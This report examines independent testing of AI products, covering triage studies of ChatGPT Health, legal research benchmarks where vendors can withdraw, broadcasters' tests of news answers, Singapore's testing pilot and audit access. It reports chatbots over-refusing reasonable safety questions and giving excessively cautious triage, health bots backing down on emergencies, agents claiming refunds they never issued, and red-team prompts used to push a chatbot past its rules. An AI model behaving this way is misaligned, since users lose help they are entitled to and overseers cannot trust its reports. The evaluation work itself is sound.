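| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours |
| D | Go to the emergency room now |

If the chatbot would normally have asked the patient a question, it had to choose a letter anyway.

News outlets reported the study's finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to the study's supplement, that was 33 of 64 answers, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health got all of them right.

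| Emergency | Answers that were not urgent enough, with measurements | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

With the textbook cases included, the failure rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in real life, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers included. If they had written one asthma scenario and nine stroke scenarios, the rate would have been below 10%.

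The 16 variations add much less information than 16 different patients would. One of the journal's peer reviewers pointed out that they had little effect on the answers, so the 960 tests weren't independent. The same problem affects the good results, because the 128 answers without an error came from only four scenarios. If those answers had been independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. With four scenarios, a product that failed on half of all emergencies would still have about a 6% chance of getting all four right.

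### How much depends on the question format

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study didn't match how people use ChatGPT for health and was "a misleading reflection" of its real-world performance. Medical Economics reported that the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a single recommendation from a single message.

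A peer reviewer had raised much the same point before publication. According to the review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the reviewer didn't find the prompts representative of what a patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then matching its advice to the four levels. The researchers replied that a fixed set of answers made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They confirmed that they had tried no other wording, and listed the format as a limitation in the paper. The reviewer also asked why the researchers based such a large claim on four emergency cases.

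Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then tested the effect of the format. They gave the original 60 cases to six leading models in four ways, using either the original wording or a version that sounded like a patient, and asking for either a letter or an answer in the model's own words. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

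| Case wording | Form of answer | Correct, all cases | Emergency answers judged not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The format made a large difference to the emergency results. Contrary to what OpenAI's objection would suggest, the most natural combination, in which the patient writes normally and the chatbot answers normally, scored worst. An earlier version of the paper, based on a different set of 17 scenarios, had argued that natural conversation "rescues" performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim in the October 2026 version.

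The free-text answers may have been safer than their scores suggest. When a patient described ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to test their glucose and ketones now and be seen that day. They also advised going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they usually marked this answer C, which means waiting 24 to 48 hours. The scale has no letter for being seen the same day. Whenever the judges marked down an answer to an emergency described in the patient's wording, they marked it C. When the models were asked for a letter in response to the same ketoacidosis message, they chose D every time, but they chose D in only 2 of 12 answers to the symptoms-only asthma case.

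This doesn't prove that the advice was equally good in both formats. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some may really have recommended less urgent care when writing freely. The researchers acknowledge this, and changed their title to blame both the format and the model instead of only the format. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also narrowed their title, which originally referred to "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" in general, after a reviewer objected that they had tested only one product.

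Part of the dispute is medical. In the version of the asthma case with measurements, the patient has a raised carbon dioxide level and poor peak flow, a measure of how fast they can breathe out. Ramaswamy and colleagues take these readings as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail, which makes the case an emergency. The symptoms-only version omits the readings, and the patient can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, but the required answer is still D. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that only D was right for the asthma cases, and all six models had trouble with the symptoms-only version in every format. One physician's audit doesn't settle the question, but the asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

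### What is left of each side's case

The replication doesn't refute all of the original findings. Given the same ketoacidosis case, blood results and four answer letters, the six models recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 5 of 16 answers, so the format alone can't explain its failures. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health recognised the condition but still advised seeing a doctor within two days. The product apparently ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, which may be why it did worse than the larger ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show how it would have answered in a different format.

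The other finding that still stands is that a banner referring users to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements. Only four of these 14 cases triggered the banner, which appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, it appeared every time when the patient gave only symptoms and never when the prompt also included normal test results. All the prompts used a similar format, so the format doesn't explain the inconsistency.

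The researchers go further and describe the alerts as "inverted", appearing more for patients at lower risk. The evidence for this is thin. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 answers when the patient had not identified a method and in 16 of 96 when they had, but all 23 came from one scenario and all 16 from another. The results show that the banner was unreliable, but not that lower risk made it more likely to appear.

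OpenAI was right that the 52% figure is not a rate for real conversations, but it has much less support for implying that real conversations go better. The original study assumed the opposite, that its clean medical descriptions were easier for the chatbot than what patients would write. Some evidence supports that assumption. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots, and only 43% then made the right decision about what to do. One person described the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same condition without that phrase and was told to take aspirin. OpenAI replied that this experiment used an older model.

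Longer conversations can also introduce new errors. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients, modelled on the expected users, to test health chatbots planned or already running in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots identified emergencies but then backed down, a failure that single-message tests can't detect. Patients may prefer a chatbot that stops insisting on a hospital visit, so the mistake could raise satisfaction ratings. A fair test of OpenAI's claim would give the real product scripted patients who answer its questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

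The dispute also distracted from a more common error, excessive caution. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 65% of answers about patients who could safely stay at home, and in 95% when they gave only symptoms. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same tendency in all 15 chatbots they tested. Those chatbots missed 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, but in 97% of all their errors they recommended care that was too urgent. An unnecessary appointment does less harm than a missed emergency, but it uses up doctors' time, and a patient who has had several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

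### Legal research tools

Law was one of the first fields to have independent product tests, partly because companies were selling research tools that they promised would avoid invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested several of these tools in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*. They asked just over 200 questions, including some built on false premises, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so on 43%.

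The study was evidence against the industry's promises, but LexisNexis still used it to advertise, announcing that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product, Ask Practical Law AI, searches a library of practical guidance and isn't Thomson Reuters's main tool for finding cases. When the Stanford team tested the main tool, it was accurate on 42% of questions, compared with 65% for the LexisNexis product, which made the LexisNexis rate about one and a half times as high.

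The rates are out of date because these products have changed so much since 2024. In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers to its own legal research questions from ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It published the results that October. Accuracy made up half of each score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the specialist products. The specialist products' advantage was in their sources, for which they scored six points higher on average. All the products except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one place.

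The human baseline may underestimate the lawyers. They tended to write short, direct answers, which could lose marks by leaving out points in the reference answer, and they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. They also could not ask follow-up questions, which they would do with a client. The test compares lawyers working without AI to the products used alone, while most firms want to know how well a lawyer works with the product.

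One set of figures in the report doesn't fit the rest. According to Vals AI, the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average margin was nine points. These figures would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but their reported lead is between five and nine. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, for example by using only the best product on each question. Until that is clear, the overall scores are safer to rely on.

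### What happens when vendors can opt out

The largest legal research companies are missing from the October report. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before the report comes out. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, which quotes an article on the study, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

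The same thing had happened earlier in the year. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes its February 2025 test of seven legal tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Vals AI evaluated LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis withdrew from the published sections. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would see the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as damning. Harvey, which received the highest overall score, had opted into six of the seven tasks. Vendors can therefore choose which tasks to be tested on, as well as which tests to enter.

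If vendors with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the published results will overstate how good the products are. Suppose ten products would each average 75% over many tests, but luck moves any one result up or down by five points. Five products score 80% and five score 70%. If the five with low scores withdraw, readers see only scores of 80%, each five points too high.

Withdrawals can affect the comparison with people even more. If every vendor whose product scored below the lawyers withdrew, each report would find that all the AI products had beaten the lawyers, whatever the quality of the products tested. Vals AI's October report did find that all four of the products it covered beat the lawyers. Those products, ChatGPT and three specialist ones, did well on questions they hadn't seen, but their results are weak evidence about legal AI as a whole.

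Buyers should treat a missing score as unknown, because a market leader may stay out of a test even if it expects to do well. It would gain few customers by coming first and could lose some by coming third. A good result helps the three specialist vendors in the October report more, because they were founded between 2017 and 2023 and don't yet have a leader's visibility. Testers can make this selection bias visible by listing every product they tested or invited, including those that withdrew.

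Neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor the broadcasters who have tested AI news answers had this problem, because anyone can ask a public chatbot questions.

### Testing answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest of the broadcasters' tests. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, journalists in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31%, and major accuracy errors affected about 20%.

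News is hard to test because the correct answer can change within a day. A chatbot that names the previous holder of an office may have been right the week before. Journalists who cover a story can spot such errors, and can also tell when an answer credits their own organisation with something it never published. An automated citation audit would miss many of these problems because it checks claims against the cited page, not the latest events.

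The 45% includes answers with serious sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. At most 14% of answers had only other kinds of significant problems. A reader who wants a quick summary of the news may not mind a missing reference, though without it they can't check the answer. The journalists may also have been stricter than neutral graders, especially on whether an answer credited its source, because AI assistants use their articles and compete with their employers for readers.

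The 45% average that made the headlines also combines very different rates for individual products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

### How tests influence companies

A test with public results gives companies a reason to compete on accuracy, because they can use good results to sell their products. Alexi, for example, advertised that it had scored 80% for accuracy in the Vals test, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Vendors have no reason to advertise a competitor's equal score, but a buyer can look up the report and find that ChatGPT also scored 80%.

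A test can also lead directly to repairs if it describes particular failures. The teams behind three health chatbots fixed the problems *SIM-UT* found before releasing the revised safety features or expanding existing services. The finding that a chatbot backs down when a patient resists going to hospital is much more useful to a developer than a score of 75%.

It is harder to tell whether the ChatGPT Health study changed the product. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its model GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Physicians had reviewed 3,500 responses from the model, older models and other physicians, and found that the new model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues had described this weakness, but OpenAI didn't attribute the improvement to their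 study, and it had been working with physicians before the study. The company also ran the comparison itself. An outside team could check the claim by testing the new product on the study's published cases and on new ones that OpenAI hasn't seen.

Publicity can exaggerate a result as well. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the study, states that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. Riddle gives 40 million as the number who consulted ChatGPT about health in any form. At the time, OpenAI had opened ChatGPT Health to only a limited group. The error makes a test of a small early release look like a test of a product used by tens of millions of people.

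### Results age quickly

Ramaswamy and colleagues published their study on 23 February 2026, about six weeks after their main tests. That is very fast for a medical journal, but the product has since changed. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a redesigned version that the company began releasing to US users in July, with newer models and the ability to draw on a patient's medical records throughout ChatGPT. The January results therefore describe an earlier version of the product, a separate health section. During its early release, people with access to that section held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it.

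A product can change during a study too. The researchers tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. They accept that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. If it did, the contrast between textbook and less obvious emergencies could partly reflect differences between two versions of the product. Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed trials in August 2026 but couldn't complete six of them, because two models they had tested in March were no longer available through the service they used.

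It is tempting to assume that any newer version will do better, but their results don't support this. They compared an older and a newer model from each of four families:

| Model family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in share of emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | No change |
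| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so a change of 3.6 points represents a single case and could be due to chance. The table still gives buyers good reason not to assume that an upgrade has fixed a known fault. The questions and grading rules may be the most durable part of a test, because testers can reuse them after each update. But companies can train their models on public questions, so testers need to keep some private.

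### From an average score to a single answer

ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of its answers to cases with one correct level of urgency, but that average is of little use to a patient with asthma. The product got 12.5% of the answers about the lungs right and all of those about hormone disorders. Those figures would be much more useful than the average if each hadn't come from a single scenario. To show with 95% confidence that a product misses fewer than 5% of asthma emergencies, a tester would need to try it on about 60 different asthma emergencies without a miss. Doing this for 20 conditions would take about 1,200 emergencies, and physicians would have to agree on the answer to each. Weilnhammer and colleagues used 28 different emergencies and estimated that chatbots miss 5.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1.8% to 15.9%.

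Both medical studies asked the chatbots how confident they were, but their responses would not have reliably shown users which answers to check. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they missed. ChatGPT Health reported slightly higher confidence on average when it was right, but only because it reported higher confidence on easier cases. Among answers to the same case, its reported confidence did not reliably indicate which were wrong.

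## Who tests, with what access and on what terms

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not need OpenAI's permission to test ChatGPT Health, while Vals AI let legal vendors withdraw before it published their results. Both testers were independent because neither built or sells the products it tested, but they did not have the same freedom. Independence also depends on who chooses the test, who pays for it, what the tester may see and who decides whether to publish.

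### Three kinds of outside tester

Some testers use the public product like any other customer. Others work for the vendor or for a deployer, an organisation that offers an AI application to its own staff or customers. Governments also run tests.

| | Tester using the public product | Tester hired by the vendor or deployer | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The tester | The tester and the client | The public body, often by agreement with the company |
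| Who pays | The tester or a funder | Usually the client | Taxpayers |
| What the tester can see | What any user sees | Whatever the client allows | Sometimes unreleased models and internal documents |
| Who decides on publication | The tester | Often the client | The public body, within any agreement with the company |

Testers who use the public product have the most freedom but the least information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that update a model in the middle of a test, or switch to a weaker one without notice when their servers are overloaded. An outside tester who doesn't know about the change may publish a single score that combines results from two different models.

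Public bodies can sometimes see more, but they usually need the company's consent. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy website, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements. Government testers also tend to concentrate on security, and a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack doesn't measure how often a legal research tool misstates a case.

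### Singapore's pilot with specialist testers

In February 2025, Singapore began a pilot, run by the AI Verify Foundation, that matched deployers with specialist testing firms. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* covers 17 deployers and 16 testers from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications tested were for internal use, and 12 had a human in the loop.

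The AI Verify Foundation required each application to contain a large language model or a similar model that handles images or sound. The application had to be live or about to go live, not an experiment. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built and deployed it, and had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it or the company's procedures.

In one case, the firm Verify AI tested a chatbot that gives road safety advice on an insurance company's public website. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation and draws mainly on a public document of about 200 pages. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* explains that Verify AI could only send questions and read the answers. The firm did not know which language model the chatbot used, and the insurer did not tell the firm what safeguards it had added.

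This was enough to test the answers a driver would receive. Verify AI had a language model write questions from passages in the document. An LLM judge then compared the chatbot's answers with those passages, while a simple program checked the citations. The firm also asked questions that the document might not cover, and sent prompts meant to make the chatbot break its rules. To find the prompts most likely to work, it trained other models to imitate the chatbot. The firm didn't know the chatbot's safeguards, which made these attacks more realistic because an attacker wouldn't know them either.

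However, Verify AI could see failures but not find their causes. The chatbot often refused to answer reasonable safety questions. An overcautious safeguard, a failed search of the document or the language model itself could have caused these refusals, and the insurer would need a different fix for each. When an answer included a claim that was missing from the document, the firm also could not tell whether the chatbot had made it up or retrieved it from somewhere else.

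The accuracy score is hard to interpret because it counted both refusals and wrong answers as errors. A driver may follow wrong advice but can look elsewhere if there is no answer.

Verify AI spent about 38 hours on the test and the insurer about eight. Generating the questions with commercial models cost less than £1,000. Verify AI sent 10,000 ordinary questions, or about 50 per page of the document. Many of them must have overlapped, so they provided less information than 10,000 separate questions from drivers would.

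The published case study describes hallucinations as frequent but doesn't give a rate, so a driver can't tell whether the chatbot invents something in 2% of its answers or 20%. The terms of the pilot's successor, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, keep the results confidential to the deployer and the tester. Participants publish the risks they considered, their methods, the difficulties they met and the effort involved. Other companies can use this information to learn how to test an application, but it doesn't show customers which applications are accurate.

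### Why testing the model is not enough

An application can fail even if the model inside it does well on every standard test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the application to the complete product built around it. The application may include document search, filters that block certain questions or answers, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools for sending emails or issuing refunds.

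Each part of an application can introduce errors or prevent them. A model may copy figures perfectly, but the brief will still be wrong if the search fetches last year's filing. A filter that checks every figure against the filing could make an application more accurate than its model. A model's test score can therefore be higher or lower than the score of the product that uses it.

The institute recommends using the application as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. For AI agents, it also advises comparing what the agent did with what it reports doing. A customer service agent might tell someone that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, and a tester who reads only the conversation would miss the error.

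Testing the parts separately still helps developers fix problems. If an application leaks private data, the developer needs to know whether the leak occurs when the application calls a tool or when it writes the answer. Many companies can also use the result of a single model test, whereas an application test applies to one product in one setting. The institute acknowledges that results from different applications are hard to compare.

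### What AI developers ask outside testers to do

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several major AI developers set up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outsiders can serve:

| Function | What the outsider does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and conclusions | The developer's test documents and, to repeat tests, a nearly identical version of the model |
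| Robustness | Tests the model with different methods, or tries to defeat its safeguards | A version close to the one users will get, and sometimes one with less safety training |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the developer's own testing | Enough information about the system to design useful tests |

The Forum's paper covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and excludes general tests of performance. But the same distinctions apply to a product that writes financial briefs. Suppose its vendor advertises a 2% error rate, measured on simple filings. An outsider who repeats the test exactly will also find about 2%. One who reviews the methods should notice that the filings were too simple. One who chooses new filings can measure how much difference that makes. An accountant who helps the vendor write better tests may improve the product, but hasn't given buyers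 an independent result.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms for outsiders who assess its models before release. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers all of them payment that never depends on their results, in money or free use of its models, though some decline.

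In return, some testers have received early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, or the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Several, including METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, have published their findings after OpenAI's review.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI released give it a lot of control over what testers publish. One requires testers to get written approval before they publish anything from the work. The same excerpt treats as confidential everything an unreleased model writes and any work testers produce with that model. Another excerpt exempts academic findings about the publicly released version from confidentiality. Readers can learn a good deal from the assessments that appear, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI has blocked or softened others.

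### The case for deeper access

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders need much more access than most get. From public information, outsiders can seldom tell the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company left out bad results. The paper proposes regular audits, in which independent experts examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Some of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work.

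Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the system's inner workings, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
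| 3: high | Several years | Complete access to models, and authority to examine any process | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and inspections at short notice | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

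Much of this has little to do with whether a product's answers are correct. Auditors at the higher levels would examine how a company protects its models from theft, who makes safety decisions and whether it is training models in secret. A company could do well on all three and still sell a product that misquotes sources. When the researchers compared their list of risks with 300 recorded AI incidents, they left out a case of invented citations in a book about machine learning because it had not caused very significant harm.

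Other parts would improve ordinary product tests. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the version they examined is the one customers use. Ramaswamy and colleagues couldn't rule out that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT Health between their two rounds of testing. With this kind of access, they would have known. Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire when a product changes in an important way, so buyers would know when a score no longer applied.

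Wider access to the finished product may be more useful for measuring accuracy than access to a model's inner workings. Verify AI needed to know what the chatbot had retrieved and which safeguards had activated, and a simple log of each answer could have shown both.

### Can a tester be independent of the company that pays?

Testers need money, and the companies they test can afford to pay them. A rule that payment can't depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester who wants another contract, or early access to the next model, still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Unpaid testers can have the same incentive. The terms of Singapore's sandbox imply that some testers worked for free in the pilot, and state that they may hope the introduction leads to paid work.

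Brundage and colleagues point to the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. In other fields, a common benchmark is that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%, which is difficult if it tests only the most advanced models, since few companies make them. Firms that test applications can stay below the limit more easily because they have many more potential clients.

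Alternatively, AI companies could pay into a shared fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. It argues that charitable funding is too small and unpredictable to support enough testing. A shared fund would make testers less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry if the companies controlled the fund. Insurers or regulators could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works and don't recommend one.

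The conflict of interest is more serious when a vendor pays for a test to use in advertising than when a deployer pays for one to decide whether to use a product. The vendor gains from a good result whether or not it is true, but the deployer would have to deal with the product's errors if it relied on a falsely good result.

### Should the results be public?

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Testers may see trade secrets, and a detailed account of how to defeat a product's safeguards would help attackers. A company may also allow a test it would otherwise refuse if the test is confidential. The insurer in the pilot might not have let anyone publish its chatbot's error rate, but it could still use the private result to fix the chatbot.

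When a test result is confidential, outsiders can't check it or compare it with others. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. If both results are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they match.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that testers give the public, trusted bodies and developers different amounts of detail. At a minimum, testers should explain the test's purpose and method, the exact version tested, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should also report the margin of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might have a true score anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another that answers 87 may be no better. A tester could publish all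 of this without revealing a trade secret or a method of attack.

When test results stay private, outsiders can at least judge the tester. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms on 14 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026), and the AI Verify Foundation has named the first accredited firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies to the firm, not to the products it tests. The criteria in the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. They don't cover who pays the firm or who controls publication, so buyers still have to ask about both.

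### Published questions or secret ones?

If a tester publishes the questions, other people can find mistakes in them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could challenge the ChatGPT Health results because they had the original 60 cases. The physician who checked their work could also dispute the required answers for asthma. Readers would have had to take the 52% figure on trust if the cases had been secret.

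Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score even if it gets no better at anything else. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, advises keeping the questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes this approach in a programme that tests models on unseen data, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

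Secret test questions may not stay secret, because a tester usually has to send them to the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often won't promise not to train on the questions. OpenAI says it has agreed to keep no data from some outside tests where necessary, which would solve the problem if testers could routinely get the same terms.

The Canadian government's guidance recommends publishing some test questions and holding back the rest. If a product scores 90% on the published questions and 75% on secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned from the published set, and 75% is the better estimate of how it handles new questions. Testers may have to hold back most of the questions, because a developer can use even a small published set to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

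### Laws that require outside testing

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but doesn't have to establish whether it picks the best candidates.

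The EU's AI Act will require outside assessment of some high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. But for most uses in hiring and credit, Article 43 lets companies assess their own systems.

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. Companies that sign must have outsiders evaluate their models for severe risks, provided they can find qualified testers. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

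In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for the government to test the most advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.
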